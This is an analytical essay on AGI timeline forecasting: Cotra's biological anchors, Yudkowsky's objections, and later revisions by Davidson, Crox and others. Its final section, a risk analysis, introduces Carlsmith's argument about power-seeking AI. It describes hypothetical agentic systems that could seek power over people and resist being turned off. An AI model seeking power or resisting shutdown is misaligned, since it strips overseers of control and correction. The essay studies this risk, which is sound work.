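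A better test is whether a method gives a later date each time someone uses it. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, an imaginary Open Philanthropy replies that Cotra's method would also have pointed to about 2050 if someone had used it in earlier years. A forecast made in 1990 that followed Platt's law would have given 2020. Yudkowsky does not examine the reply, and the character who speaks for him answers that people keep trying this and it never works.

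Kokotajlo considered the law central to the dispute. Adam Shimi, another commenter, thought it was the least important part of the dialogue, because Yudkowsky's other arguments would be the same without it. Shimi is right about the next argument, which does not rely on the record of past forecasts.

### What a brain's computation is evidence of

Yudkowsky's main argument concerns cause and effect:

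1. The date of AGI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI takes at each level of knowledge.
2. Forecasters can extrapolate only the amount of computing power.
3. A brain's computation could make up for what they don't know only if brains and AI systems turned computation into intelligence in similar ways.
4. Brains and AI systems do this in very different ways.
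5. A brain's computation is therefore no guide to the date.

He illustrates the second premise with a joke, "Moore's Law of Mad Science", in which the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every eighteen months. Suppose somebody estimates that it now takes an IQ of 200, and that the smartest people have 190. The world would then be in danger in fifteen years. Even if the rate of decline is exactly right, the date is worthless, because the 200 was a guess. Guessing it in several ways, with wide margins of error on each, would not help.

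Yudkowsky illustrates the difference between brains and machines with electric power. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year computers could first draw 20 watts, since everyone can see that chips and neurons use energy differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that people miss this only because they don't know how either a brain or a future AGI does it. For instance, a typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a brain can take only about a hundred successive steps in a quick act of perception, and it compensates by using vast numbers of neurons at once. A chip can carry out a billion steps one after another. Some tasks take little computation when done in a long sequence and far more when done in parallel, so Yudkowsky considers it obvious that a skilled enough builder could make a mind that uses less computation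 than a brain.

Karnofsky replied that he would take the 20 watts seriously in a world where AI improved steadily as it used more power and nobody had a better measure. In that world, AI would show insect-like abilities at about an insect's power consumption, and it would begin to succeed at vision and speech as its power consumption came within a few orders of magnitude of a human brain's. He thinks computation is a better measure, and that scientists are more likely to match the brain's efficiency in using computation than its efficiency in using power.

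Alexander's own analogy in *Biological Anchors* is a Victorian scientist who wonders when people will build ships that travel through space. The scientist notices that the moon already does so, and works out when ships will be as big as the moon. With a little fudging, the answer is 2052. The scientist's mistake is to track size when space travel depends on knowing how rockets work. But Alexander also notes that computation, unlike size, can replace understanding if there is enough of it. With unlimited computing power, someone with no idea how to design a mind could rerun evolution, and someone with no idea how to play Go could search every possible game. Better ideas reduce the amount of computation needed, and Cotra's model has an input for that.

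It is still unknown how much computation a machine needs to match a given amount of computation in a brain. A commenter, ESRogs, suggested estimating this from how much computation existing systems use to match people at particular tasks, and from how that amount changes over time. Alexander found some reassurance in Christiano's comparison of natural and human technologies, where nature's advantage is usually a few orders of magnitude. But he noticed that the advantages ranged over five orders of magnitude and changed over time. Solar panels, for example, had been far worse relative to plants a few decades earlier. So the brain's computation is some evidence, but too weak to support a median date by itself.

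### Whether new ideas follow hardware

In the highest-rated comment on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Carl Shulman, an independent researcher with links to both Open Philanthropy and MIRI, questioned whether a forecaster needs to predict knowledge separately. He argued that the computing power used for AI has grown by many orders of magnitude, while human labour has grown by only a few. Extra compute improves systems directly, lets researchers run more experiments, and makes methods that work well only on a large scale more attractive. Some of what looks like progress in ideas is therefore a result of better hardware. Shulman would forecast from compute, labour and time together, but give compute the most attention because it changes the most.

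Vanessa Kosoy objected that algorithms would keep improving even with a constant amount of labour, since the same number of researchers would go on having new ideas. She asked whether older methods could keep up with newer ones if given more compute, and whether Eliza-style chatbots, which follow simple scripts, could ever match GPT-3. Yudkowsky had already included a similar test in the dialogue. He reasoned that if better algorithms halve the compute requirement only every two or three years, then 2017 techniques should have been able to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with about twice the compute. Techniques from 2006 should have been able to produce a professional-level Go program with eight to sixteen times the compute of AlphaGo, which beat the best human players ten years later. He found this implausible because in 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train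 networks more than a few layers deep.

Mark Xu suggested how both sides could be right. Each algorithm improves with more compute within a certain range, beyond which the returns fall steeply. Where their ranges overlap, old and new algorithms perform about equally well. New ones matter mainly because they keep improving with more compute after the old ones have stopped. Hardware could then set the pace of progress even though more compute would not have turned Eliza into GPT-3, as long as someone finds the next algorithm soon after the hardware for it exists.

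Christiano compared how much hardware and software had contributed to progress in computer chess, using Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995, and a much later program. Modern software would have let a team win that championship with about 50 times less compute than Fritz used, while modern hardware would have cut the cost by much more than 1,000 times. By that measure, hardware contributed more. But software mattered far more for reaching the 2015 standard of play, because the old programs could not reach it even with extra hardware.

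Shulman's argument is a good reason to use computing power to estimate the pace of AI, and it influenced Alexander more than almost anything else in the debate. It gives less support to Cotra's particular figures. Kosoy pointed out that, on Xu's account, present algorithms might soon reach diminishing returns, and their successors might need quite different amounts of compute for a network of the same size. Cotra's three neural-network anchors, which together receive 65% of the weight, assume the relationship between network size and compute that researchers had observed by 2020.

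### How far the inputs can move the date

The complaint about adjustable inputs takes up very little of the dialogue. When the imaginary Open Philanthropy says that algorithmic progress halves costs every two or three years, Yudkowsky's character remarks that he had been wondering which "tunable underdetermined parameters" let the model hit thirty years so exactly. In the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Kokotajlo took this seriously as an argument, which would run:

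1. The evidence leaves several of the model's inputs uncertain by orders of magnitude.
2. Different defensible values for them give dates decades apart.
3. The people who choose the values already have a sense of which dates sound reasonable.
4. The model's median may therefore reflect that sense more than any fact about brains or computers.

Cotra's own runs support the second premise. Her conservative inputs give a median of 2090, and her aggressive inputs give one that is probably soon after 2036. A user can therefore place the date anywhere within about half a century without choosing inputs she would call unreasonable.

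Alexander got a smaller change when he tried the spreadsheet for *Biological Anchors*. He altered the weights, cut the limit on spending from 1% of national output to 0.1%, lowered economic growth from 3% to 2%, and slowed the halving of computing prices from every 2.5 years to every 3.5. He also sped up algorithmic progress, so that the computation required halved every 1.5 years. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes made little difference. But faster algorithmic progress makes the date earlier and most of the other changes make it later, so their effects partly cancelled out.

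The close agreement between the answers did make Alexander nervous. Four of the six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050, even though they require hugely different amounts of compute. Forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, had a median of 2052, and a survey of AI experts gave 2062. The agreement between anchors is less remarkable than it looks, because Cotra's medium-horizon inputs for spending, prices and algorithms together amount to 1.4 doublings a year. Until the limits on spending and algorithms start to matter, an anchor that needs a thousand times more compute gives a date only about seven years later.

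Karnofsky denied that everyone who uses the model arrives at thirty years. His own median was forty years, and he knew several people who had read the same report and settled on fifteen or less. This answers the charge that Cotra's method automatically yields Platt's number, but it also confirms that readers can get very different dates from it. He valued the report partly because it made such disagreements concrete. Someone who just feels that AGI is thirty years away can just as easily be wrong, and other people have a harder time finding the mistake.

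### A cheaper route, sooner

So far the arguments give no reason to expect AGI before 2050 rather than after it. Yudkowsky does offer one:

1. AI researchers want results early and at low cost, so they look for cheaper methods than the one in any published forecast.
2. Knowledge about how to build AI accumulates, so the cheapest route keeps getting cheaper.
3. Thirty years is long enough for large changes of method in a field with so many researchers.
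4. If the methods of 2020 would succeed around 2050, somebody will therefore probably succeed sooner with a better one.

Cotra accounts for algorithmic progress by steadily reducing the compute needed for the same kind of training. Yudkowsky was thinking of a switch to a different kind of method, and gave examples of earlier switches. In 2007 the leading entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films, combined 107 separate models. Nobody had a standard way to get better results by putting the same effort into one larger model until deep learning provided one. He thought that even a fairly modest advance, such as a better way to train several smaller networks and combine them, could upset Cotra's calculations.

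Karnofsky replied that Cotra had considered other routes, and quoted at length from the section of her report that discusses them. He also thought Yudkowsky was too confident that a new approach would replace deep learning. Deep learning, he said, had produced most of the breakthroughs in AI for nearly a decade, and neural networks had been a leading contender for most of the field's history. If approaches had changed more often before 2012, that was probably because none of them had been making much progress.

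Alexander noticed a problem with using this history against Cotra. On Yudkowsky's reading, Moravec expected AI too early because he missed the change to systems with an enormous training phase, which need more computation than he had assumed. The next change of method could also raise the amount needed. Yudkowsky therefore has to argue that Cotra's forecast is too late, the opposite of her predecessors' error.

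In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the imaginary Open Philanthropy also argues that if training a huge network would work, 2050 is a reasonable upper limit, and a more efficient method may well arrive sooner. If it might not work, 2050 is not much of a limit, but it isn't predictably too late either. Yudkowsky's character admits that there is "some justice" in this and divides his position into two claims. The first is that biological estimates provide very little information about when AGI will arrive. The second, based on his own picture of AI, is that Cotra's dates are too late. The concession is fair, but it leaves his expectation of an earlier date resting on his own judgement about AI, and he declined to give a probability distribution or even a median year.

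For readers who insist on using biology, Yudkowsky suggests a compromise with two anchors. In 1960, somebody with unlimited computing power and no understanding of minds might have had to rerun evolution, which would take about 10⁴³ operations. Gradient descent reduced that requirement by about ten orders of magnitude, and future discoveries should bring it closer to the computation of a single brain. Kokotajlo answered that Cotra's model already does this, because it spreads its probability between the computation of a human lifetime and that of all evolution, and lowers the requirement over time.

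Humbali gives another argument for a late date, which is that anyone unsure of a short timeline should spread out their probabilities, moving the median later. Yudkowsky objects that the same reasoning would support a median 50,000 years away, which is even more spread out. If the chance is the same every year, that median leaves only about a 1% chance of AGI in the next thousand years, which even Humbali would call overconfident. Doubt about a forecast does not show which way to move it. Yudkowsky says that Open Philanthropy had not made Humbali's argument.

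### When an expensive route sets a limit

Karnofsky's main defence was that Cotra's point about cheaper routes sets a limit on the date: if the expensive route works, AI should arrive by the time somebody can afford it. In symbols,

P(AI by year Y) ≥ P(the expensive route works and is affordable by year Y).

Cotra's forecast can be read as a soft upper bound on when AGI will arrive. On this reading, the possibility of a method that needs less compute is no objection, because such a method would only make AGI arrive before the bound. The same applies to the objection that the first AGI will not resemble Cotra's network.

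Yudkowsky answered that the limit holds only if the compute-heavy route can work. He thought that it probably could not, and that a GPT-style network would stop improving well before reaching human intelligence. Karnofsky thought that a design fairly close to GPT's, though not necessarily the same, would probably be sufficient, given enough compute and several decades to find improvements.

They disagreed similarly about evolution. Karnofsky accepted that 10⁴³ operations might be a bad median but could not see how it was irrelevant, since people should be able to use computation at least as intelligently as natural selection did. Christiano explained how even a very high limit can affect near-term forecasts. If the requirement is known only to lie somewhere in the next twenty orders of magnitude, each order of magnitude gets a probability of about 5%, or 2.5% if the limit is forty orders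 of magnitude away. A commenter called Veedrac replied that neural networks are a different algorithm from evolution and could stop improving before they reach AGI, so a limit on what evolution needs does not apply to them.

The bound's usefulness therefore depends largely on how likely the route is to work. Cotra gave only a 10% chance that all her anchors were too low. Raising that to 50%, and reducing the other weights in proportion, cuts the model's probability of transformative AI by 2052 from 50% to 28%. The probability by 2100 is only about 44%, so the model no longer gives a median date within the century.

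## Why the forecast came out too late

In 2022, within two years of her original forecast, Cotra revised her median date for transformative AI to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which built on hers, gave a median of about 2043. In 2025 John Crox put newer data into Davidson's model and got about 2030. These revisions changed different inputs, so comparing them helps locate the error.

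### Cotra's own revision

Cotra's largest change was to her idea of what a transformative model must do. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought that automating most of machine-learning research and engineering would be enough, because such a model would soon help build models that could do the other work. If human researchers were ten years from building an AI scientist, for example, AI developers that sped up the field tenfold would cut that to one year. Automating one field should also be easier than automating all of them, so the first transformative model could be smaller.

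The lower bar also made long training horizons less important. Cotra had expected them mainly because a transformative model might have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Two years later, she no longer believed that the first transformative models would need this ability, though she had seen little evidence that training it would take less compute than she had thought. A coding model can stay close to its training data, and there is plenty of it, from public repositories to recordings of engineers' keystrokes. Code also shows most of the reasoning behind a program, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and laboratory work. She therefore gave explicit weight to the possibility that scaling up language models to about the size of a brain would be enough. Language models have a horizon of about one second, compared with a median of 32 seconds for her short-horizon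 anchor.

Cotra also made a simpler correction, to the price of compute. She had started from 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2020, and now found that this was almost ten times too low because of three separate factors (2.5, 2.5 and 1.5). An error in the starting level shifts the forecast by a fixed amount. At the 1.4 doublings a year in her medium-horizon settings, starting ten times too low makes the forecast a little over two years later.

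A 2022 result made Cotra's forecast later. The result, known as Chinchilla after the language model that DeepMind trained to test it, indicated that training data should grow in proportion to the number of parameters. Cotra had assumed that it grew with the 0.8 power of that number. Because her method fixes the size of the network by comparison with the brain, the new law raised the compute she estimated training would need. Commenters found this odd, since developers could now get better performance from the same compute and could still train the old way if they chose. The result delays the forecast only if the network has to be as large as Cotra assumed, and her framework had no good way to account for the possibility that a smaller network, trained on more data, might do the same job.

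None of the revisions she listed simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress, but she wrote that she had not thought much about her trend lines, and that a better model would link progress to research spending and labour. In the comments, one reader asked whether she still assumed that efficiency doubled every two and a half years, since Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI reportedly thought that newer data pointed to one year. Someone also pointed out that the Hernandez and Brown paper, her main source for this rate, reported faster gains for some transformers, the type of network used in GPT-3, than for image classifiers.

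### Davidson's feedback loops

Davidson's model accounts for AI systems speeding up the research that produces their successors, which Cotra had only discussed. It keeps her anchors. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson used the same method as Cotra to estimate how much training compute AGI requires.

In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Alexander describes two feedback loops. In the first, impressive AI attracts investment, which pays for larger training runs. In the second, AI takes over some of the work of designing algorithms and chips. Davidson assumed that investment would jump at a "wakeup" around 2034. Within months of the model's release, Alexander found that date far too conservative.

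The research loop becomes powerful because training a model takes much more compute than running one. Davidson gives an example in which developers train an AGI with 10³² FLOP over four months and then use a tenth of the same hardware to run copies of it:

10³² FLOP ÷ 10⁷ seconds × 0.1 ÷ 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per copy = 10⁸ copies.

If 20,000 good researchers now double the efficiency of AI software every two years, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. Davidson assumes that doublings will be a hundred times harder by the time AGI exists, so the next one would take four million. 100 million copies of the AGI would finish that work in about two weeks, though Davidson says roughly a month.

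The copies might still have to wait for a training run to finish or a factory to make more chips. Davidson accounts for this with a standard economic model of how well one input can substitute for another. Its parameter ρ controls how much the tasks AI cannot do hold up everything else, and he sets it at −0.5, a value taken from similar cases in economics. The model no longer produces an explosion in software progress if the bottlenecks are much stronger or if researchers gain very little from working in parallel.

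Open Philanthropy's summary of the report gives a best guess that an AI able to automate all cognitive tasks would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as one that could readily automate 20% of them, weighted by their economic value in 2020. Davidson's median estimate of the time between the two is three years.

Even so, the overall median was only about nine years earlier than Cotra's. (Crox gives the original date as about 2040, for AI that can automate the whole economy.) The feedback is strongest once AI does a large share of the research, and by then developers have made most of the progress they need. Before that, the date depends on ordinary growth in spending, hardware and algorithms, and Davidson's rate for algorithms was close to Cotra's.

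### The inputs and the measurements

Crox compared the inputs with data that Epoch AI had collected since 2020. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the comparison showed that Cotra and Davidson did well on the growth of spending and the price of compute. But they didn't account for training runs getting longer, which gives developers more FLOP from the same chips. They also greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, assuming that efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, while Epoch AI's figure was about 200%. At 30%, the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every 2.6 years, compared with less than eight months at 200%.

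For effective compute as a whole, they expected growth of 3.6x a year, and the measured figure was 10.7x. A simplified calculation gives a sense of the difference. Suppose that AGI needs twelve orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-3, about 10³⁵ FLOP by the algorithms of 2020, and that growth stays constant at a factor of g a year. The wait in years is then

t = 12 ÷ log₁₀ g.

| Physical compute, growth a year | Algorithms, growth a year | Effective compute, growth a year | Years to close the gap |
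|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8x (expected) | 1.3x (expected) | 3.6x | 22 |
| 3.6x (measured) | 1.3x (expected) | 4.7x | 18 |
| 2.8x (expected) | 3.0x (measured) | 8.3x | 13 |
| 3.6x (measured) | 3.0x (measured) | 10.7x | 12 |

The 2.8x is 3.6 divided by 1.3. The figure 3.6x appears twice by coincidence. Cotra and Davidson expected it for compute and algorithms combined, while Epoch AI measured it for physical compute alone.

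Counting from 2020, the wait ends in about 2042 with the expected inputs and 2032 with the measured ones. Correcting only the algorithmic input accounts for nine years of that ten-year difference. A tenfold error in the amount of compute that AGI requires moves the date in the first row by less than two years because, unlike an error in a growth rate, it doesn't compound.

The simplification ignores Cotra's wide distribution of requirements and her limits on spending and algorithmic gains. It also assumes faster growth than her spreadsheet does. After 2025 the spreadsheet has spending double only every two years, and effective compute for the medium-horizon anchor grows by about 2.6x a year. At that rate the gap takes 28 years to close, which is nearer to her actual median. Crox's own comparison shows a correspondingly larger shortfall than Alexander's, with growth of about 2.5x a year in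 Davidson's original settings against roughly 12x in the data.

The estimate of algorithmic progress was too low partly because Cotra assumed slower progress than her main source reported. That source's 44-fold improvement in seven years is about 1.7x a year. Using 1.7x in the table instead of 1.3x, with her expected growth in compute, would have cut the wait from 22 years to 18. The rest of the error came from the evidence itself. Later research found that measured progress can differ by an order of magnitude depending on the task. Matching the 2012 image classifier had become an easy task on which researchers had already made the obvious improvements, while they still had much more room to improve at the frontier. Cotra had worried that a narrow benchmark would exaggerate progress towards a transformative model, but it understated that progress.

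The newer figure of 3x a year is also fairly imprecise. Researchers can count chips and hours, but they have to infer algorithmic efficiency by comparing the performance of different models, and the answer depends on which measure of performance they choose. An improvement that saves a great deal of compute for one generation of models may save less for the next, in which case multiplying compute by a single efficiency factor is misleading. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) treats algorithmic innovation as important mainly because it lets developers use more compute. If this is right, slower growth in compute would also reduce the threefold gain.

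If physical compute grows at its measured rate, the simplified calculation gives a wait of 14 years with algorithmic progress of 2x a year, and just under ten years with 5x. Uncertainty about algorithmic progress therefore changes the wait by several years, but any rate in this range makes it much shorter than the original 22 years.

### What took Davidson's model to 2030

When Crox reran Davidson's model, faster growth rates alone moved the date for full economic automation from 2040 to late 2034. Alexander writes that the rerun gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but that leaves out half of what Crox did.

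Crox also lowered his estimate of the compute that full automation requires. He estimated that the best systems of late 2024 could already automate between 1% and 10% of the tasks in AI research and development, and chose 2.5% as a central figure. The evidence included METR tests in which two leading models scored about as well as human researchers when each had about four hours. He then used Davidson's estimate of how much more compute it takes to go from automating a small share of tasks to automating all of them. This gave about 2 × 10³² effective FLOP, compared with 10³⁶ in the original model. This change alone moved the date from 2040 to 2032.

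Both changes together gave late 2028. Crox then allowed for growth to slow somewhat and ran three scenarios. The aggressive one gave 2026, the central one 2027 or 2028, and the conservative one 2035, for an average of about 2030.

Crox considered the new growth rates uncontroversial and the new requirement more debatable. The new requirement replaces an estimate derived from the brain with one extrapolated from what existing systems can do, and its central figure of 2.5% is a judgement based on little direct measurement. The calculation still affects how to interpret Cotra's error, because correcting the growth rates alone moves the model's forecast to the mid-2030s. Reaching 2030 also takes a requirement several thousand times lower than the one Davidson took from the biological anchors.

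### Critics who looked inside the model

Two earlier critics had examined the inputs and identified possible sources of error. One, the pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist, argued that Cotra's elaborate calculation depended almost entirely on the assumption that Moore's law, the long-running growth in computing power for a given price, would continue. With her other inputs unchanged, the chance of transformative AI by 2100 was 34% if computers never improved, 52% if they improved nearly a thousandfold, and 78% under her own assumption of a further ten-thousandfold improvement.

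Christiano, who is married to Cotra, replied that a model of this kind should behave this way. Cotra had spread her probability over about twenty orders of magnitude, so each additional factor of ten in computing power should add roughly five percentage points, and the results are close to that. He also thought that physics and ordinary technological trends limit the plausible range for hardware, and that even a change of seven orders of magnitude over the century hardly affects a forecast for the next ten or twenty years. This is a good answer for near-term dates but a weaker one for the 78%, which a reader could easily take for a finding about AI even though it depends heavily on a forecast about chips.

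Nostalgebraist also noted, almost in passing, that the 34% chance with no hardware progress came from Cotra's algorithmic forecast, the input she had researched least. Alexander thinks Nostalgebraist was wrong about Moore's law, since AGI seems likely to arrive before chips stop improving, but right that a complicated model can depend on one or two poorly researched numbers.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, worked through the inputs in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022). These were the main differences:

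| Input or result | Cotra, 2020 | Hobbhahn's best guess, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency doubles every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.3 to 1.6 years |
| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 2.8 years |
| Size of model compared with the brain | 10 times | about a third |
| Weight on the evolution anchor | 10% | 3% |
| Weight on the genome anchor | 10% | 1% |
| Median date | about 2052 | about 2036 |

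He reasoned that a person learns from little data, one experience at a time, and may need a larger brain to make up for it. A machine can learn from far more data in parallel, so it might need only a smaller network. He also thought Cotra had left out better compilers, software libraries and specialised chips, as well as the help AI already gave its developers.

Hobbhahn was right that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, but his range, equivalent to 54% to 70% a year, was still well below the later measurement. His date moved as far as it did partly because he assumed a smaller network, for which he had only indirect evidence. The one change that made his forecast later, slower progress in hardware, was mistaken. He had compared chips at a high numerical precision that AI developers no longer relied on, and he withdrew the point in December 2023. By then his median was 2030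 or earlier.

Hobbhahn argued more generally that Cotra's single values for hardware and algorithmic progress made her forecast overconfident. In the simplified calculation above, raising the algorithmic rate from 1.3x to 3x shortens the wait by nine years. If Cotra had used a distribution that covered both values, her forecast would have given an early date a higher probability, and she would have had a reason to research that input more carefully. As it was, she gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as the median of early 2026.

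Davidson ran his model many times, drawing each of sixteen main parameters and about fifty others from a distribution, but the forecast was still too late. Sampling this way helps only if the distributions are wide enough to include the right values.

### One bad input, or a bad method?

In February 2026 Alexander argued in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that Cotra's framework had held up. Developers improved AI mainly by using more compute, and better algorithms acted like additional compute, as she had assumed. No new kind of AI had made the calculation irrelevant. He attributed the failure to one wrong input, made worse by smaller errors, all in the same direction. He added that such mistakes can ruin an otherwise good forecast.

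Alexander does credit Yudkowsky with one piece of reasoning. Yudkowsky expected AI before 2050 because he thought either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better in the meantime. Alexander thinks deep learning did succeed quickly.

A reply on LessWrong rejected this verdict and gave three reasons for thinking that Cotra's method could not have produced a trustworthy number, whatever rate of algorithmic progress she put into it.

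The first was the evolution anchor, in which nematodes account for more than 90% of the computation. The critic sees no connection between how much thinking individual worms did and how hard it was to evolve a human mind, and takes the figure as a sign that the reasoning behind it had gone wrong. Alexander had defended the anchors by saying that the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the date. The critic compares this to an economist who forecasts 2.5% growth but gives a 10% chance to the Second Coming and another 10% to the arrival of aliens with advanced technology. A prime minister who read that forecast would doubt the remaining 80% of it, even though the two unlikely events might cancel out.

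The forecast would still have been late without the evolution anchor, which had a weight of only 10%. Removing it and increasing the other weights in proportion raises the model's probability of transformative AI by 2052 from 50% to 56% at most. Nuño Sempere also reasonably objected that the anchor's compute estimate is too low, because rerunning evolution would mean simulating the animals' environment as well as their nervous systems, which could add many orders of magnitude.

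The critic's second reason was that averaging guesses doesn't always improve an estimate. If each of five factors in a Fermi estimate is off by about a factor of two in a random direction, the product will typically be off by a factor of four or five, but this fails if one of the factors is wrong by an enormous amount. Averaging has a similar limit. Two ways of measuring how many deaths a malaria net prevents are attempts at the same number, so their average should be better than either. A human lifetime and the history of evolution are different guesses about what building AGI involves, and averaging them helps only if the person who came up with them had some idea what the right guess would look like.

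This is right about what averaging can do, but Cotra used her weights as probabilities for rival hypotheses, which is normal, and not to cancel measurement errors. The result is only as good as the hypotheses and their weights. It is still hard to say whether she chose good hypotheses, because nobody has built a transformative model and counted the FLOP. Alexander admits that the middle anchors may have succeeded by luck.

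Other methods available at the time would have done worse than Cotra's if AGI arrives around 2030. Epoch AI compiled a table of five forecasting models, and Cotra's has the earliest median. A model based on emulating a human brain gives 2064, and the other three, which rely on the history of technology and science or on general patterns in innovation, give dates after 2100.

Alexander's evidence on the anchors is less clear than he suggests. METR measures AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete would take people, and by early 2026 that time was approaching a day. He concludes that this rules out the anchor with a horizon of seconds. But Cotra's horizon is the time that passes in training before a model gets useful feedback. A system trained mostly on predicting the next word, with a horizon of about a second, might learn to do tasks that take hours. METR's results show that current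 systems are not yet AGI, but not which of Cotra's horizons best describes the training that AGI will need.

### Whether test-time compute was a new paradigm

The critic's third reason was test-time compute, which became important in 2024. It means letting a model do much more computation when it answers a question, typically by writing out a long chain of reasoning. By the critic's estimate, GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, while each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Progress continued anyway, and the critic credits test-time compute. That looks like the sort of change Yudkowsky had in mind when he said people would find other routes to better AI.

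Alexander agrees that something changed around 2024, when the trend in the length of tasks that AI could complete became steeper. He does not think the change involved a large enough insight to count as Yudkowsky's new paradigm, and he doubts that it explains Cotra's error, because its effect is small on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude.

A commenter on the LessWrong reply defended Cotra in more detail. The commenter argued that test-time compute had provided perhaps two years of progress at almost no cost, but that running a model for longer and longer on each problem soon costs more than hiring a person. The reinforcement learning behind these models, in which a system learns from whether its attempts succeed, is also less efficient than ordinary training, by a factor of a thousand or more in the commenter's estimate. Developers made rapid gains because they had started from almost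 nothing. On this view, pre-training still accounted for most of the improvement in AI and could produce more.

Epoch AI takes a position between the two, since it treats the compute used to train models and the compute used to run them as parts of the same trend. This supports Alexander's claim that compute still drives progress. It fits less well with Cotra's model, which counts only training compute. If developers can get similar gains by using more compute each time they run a model, training compute alone no longer fully measures a system's capability.

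The critic has identified a real omission, but it is too small to explain why Cotra's forecast was twenty years too late. The growth rates that Crox corrected account for much more of the error.

### What Kokotajlo kept

Kokotajlo found parts of Cotra's framework useful, though his own forecasts were much earlier. He later led the work on *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI surpasses people within a few years. He recalled that when Cotra's spreadsheet came out, he changed each input to a value he thought more accurate and got a median of about 2030. He also praised Davidson's model as the best available when it appeared, and urged people to spend ten minutes changing its settings.

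He kept the idea of forecasting effective compute from chip supply, developers' spending and algorithmic improvements. The compute forecast for *AI 2027* uses much the same approach. He replaced the biological anchors with his own estimates of how much compute AGI would take.

People on LessWrong disagree about how much credit Cotra deserves for this. One commenter saw nothing in Kokotajlo's models that really built on hers. The reply to Alexander pointed out that Kokotajlo had replaced her estimate of the requirement, which is the hard part of the problem. And if a careful user can get 2030 from the spreadsheet that gave Cotra 2052, most of the forecast must come from the user. But the spreadsheet made it possible to see what Kokotajlo and Cotra disagreed about. Someone who thought algorithms were improving by 200% a year could enter that number and get an earlier date without settling how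 brains work.

Crox, much like Kokotajlo, based the requirement on the performance of existing AI. That was much harder in 2020, because GPT-3 could do so little useful research that a forecaster had almost nothing to extrapolate from, so Cotra used a comparison with the brain instead. By 2025 forecasters could measure progress on the work they cared about.

### Timelines at the end of 2026

Alexander described most estimates in early 2026 as falling between the late 2020s and the 2040s, with later dates coming mainly from people who expect current methods to fail. Cotra had revised her forecast again by then, and a LessWrong commenter compared her newer view with the 2020 model and found that she had raised her probabilities for the next several years about fivefold. The 2020 model gave 5% by 2028 and about 10% by 2032. The comparison is rough, because the newer figures are for a weaker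 milestone than transformative AI and the 2020 model estimated only when somebody could afford the training run.

Much now depends on how soon AI can do AI research itself. In February 2026, Alexander wrote in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that self-improvement had barely begun to have an effect. He reported a guess by forecasters at the AI Futures Project that it would start seriously once AI could complete tasks that take people between a few weeks and a few months. He wrote that AI could then complete tasks of about six hours, and that this length was doubling roughly every five months. If that pace held, AI would be able to complete tasks of three working weeks around the end of 2027 and three working months in late 2028. But he also warned that METR's measurements of task length do not translate perfectly into real work.

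In Crox's central scenario, AI could automate about 10% of AI research tasks by the end of 2025 and 20% by the end of 2026. Those figures cover only AI research, while Davidson's 20% threshold covers cognitive work throughout the economy. Nobody has shown that AI crossed that wider threshold at the end of 2026, but if it did, another four orders of magnitude at 10.7x a year would take just under four years, which again points to about 2030.

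AGI may still not arrive until the 2040s, partly because the growth that made Cotra's forecast late cannot continue for long. Crox estimated that spending could keep rising at its recent rate only until about 2030. After that, each leading developer would need hundreds of billions of dollars for the data centres to train its next generation of models, and about as much again to sell access to them. Cotra made a similar point in 2022 to explain why her yearly probabilities fell after 2040. Once spending levels off, each further tenfold increase in compute will take longer, so if AGI has not arrived by then, the wait could be much longer than the recent trend implies.

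## The six-premise estimate of risk from power-seeking AI

Only the first of the six premises in Carlsmith's estimate concerns timelines. The other five concern what people do with the dangerous kind of AI once they can build it, and whether they can recover if they lose control of it. Carlsmith estimated about a 5% chance that all six would be true by 2070.

The argument starts from the worry that intelligent agents can reshape the world, so building agents much more intelligent than people is "playing with fire". Writers on AI often point out that the fate of chimpanzees now depends on humans because humans are cleverer. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled them. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people will have considerable say in how AI develops. He therefore makes a narrower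 argument about one kind of system. His *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, condensed for an Oxford University Press collection, compares building such systems to creating "a second advanced species".

### Why a planner might seek power whatever its goal

An APS system has three properties. It has advanced capability, meaning that it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. It engages in agentic planning, meaning that it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It also has strategic awareness, meaning that its model is accurate enough to predict the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. Such a system could work out about as well as a person what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning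 it off.

AlphaGo plans, but it doesn't qualify as an APS system because it models only the Go board. A language model that writes a business plan on request doesn't qualify either, unless it chooses its words to achieve some objective of its own. An APS system need not be an AGI, though. A system that excelled only at hacking could qualify, and so could a collection of simpler programs that together act as a planner. Carlsmith deliberately made the definition broad and warned that some systems that meet it might not be very threatening.

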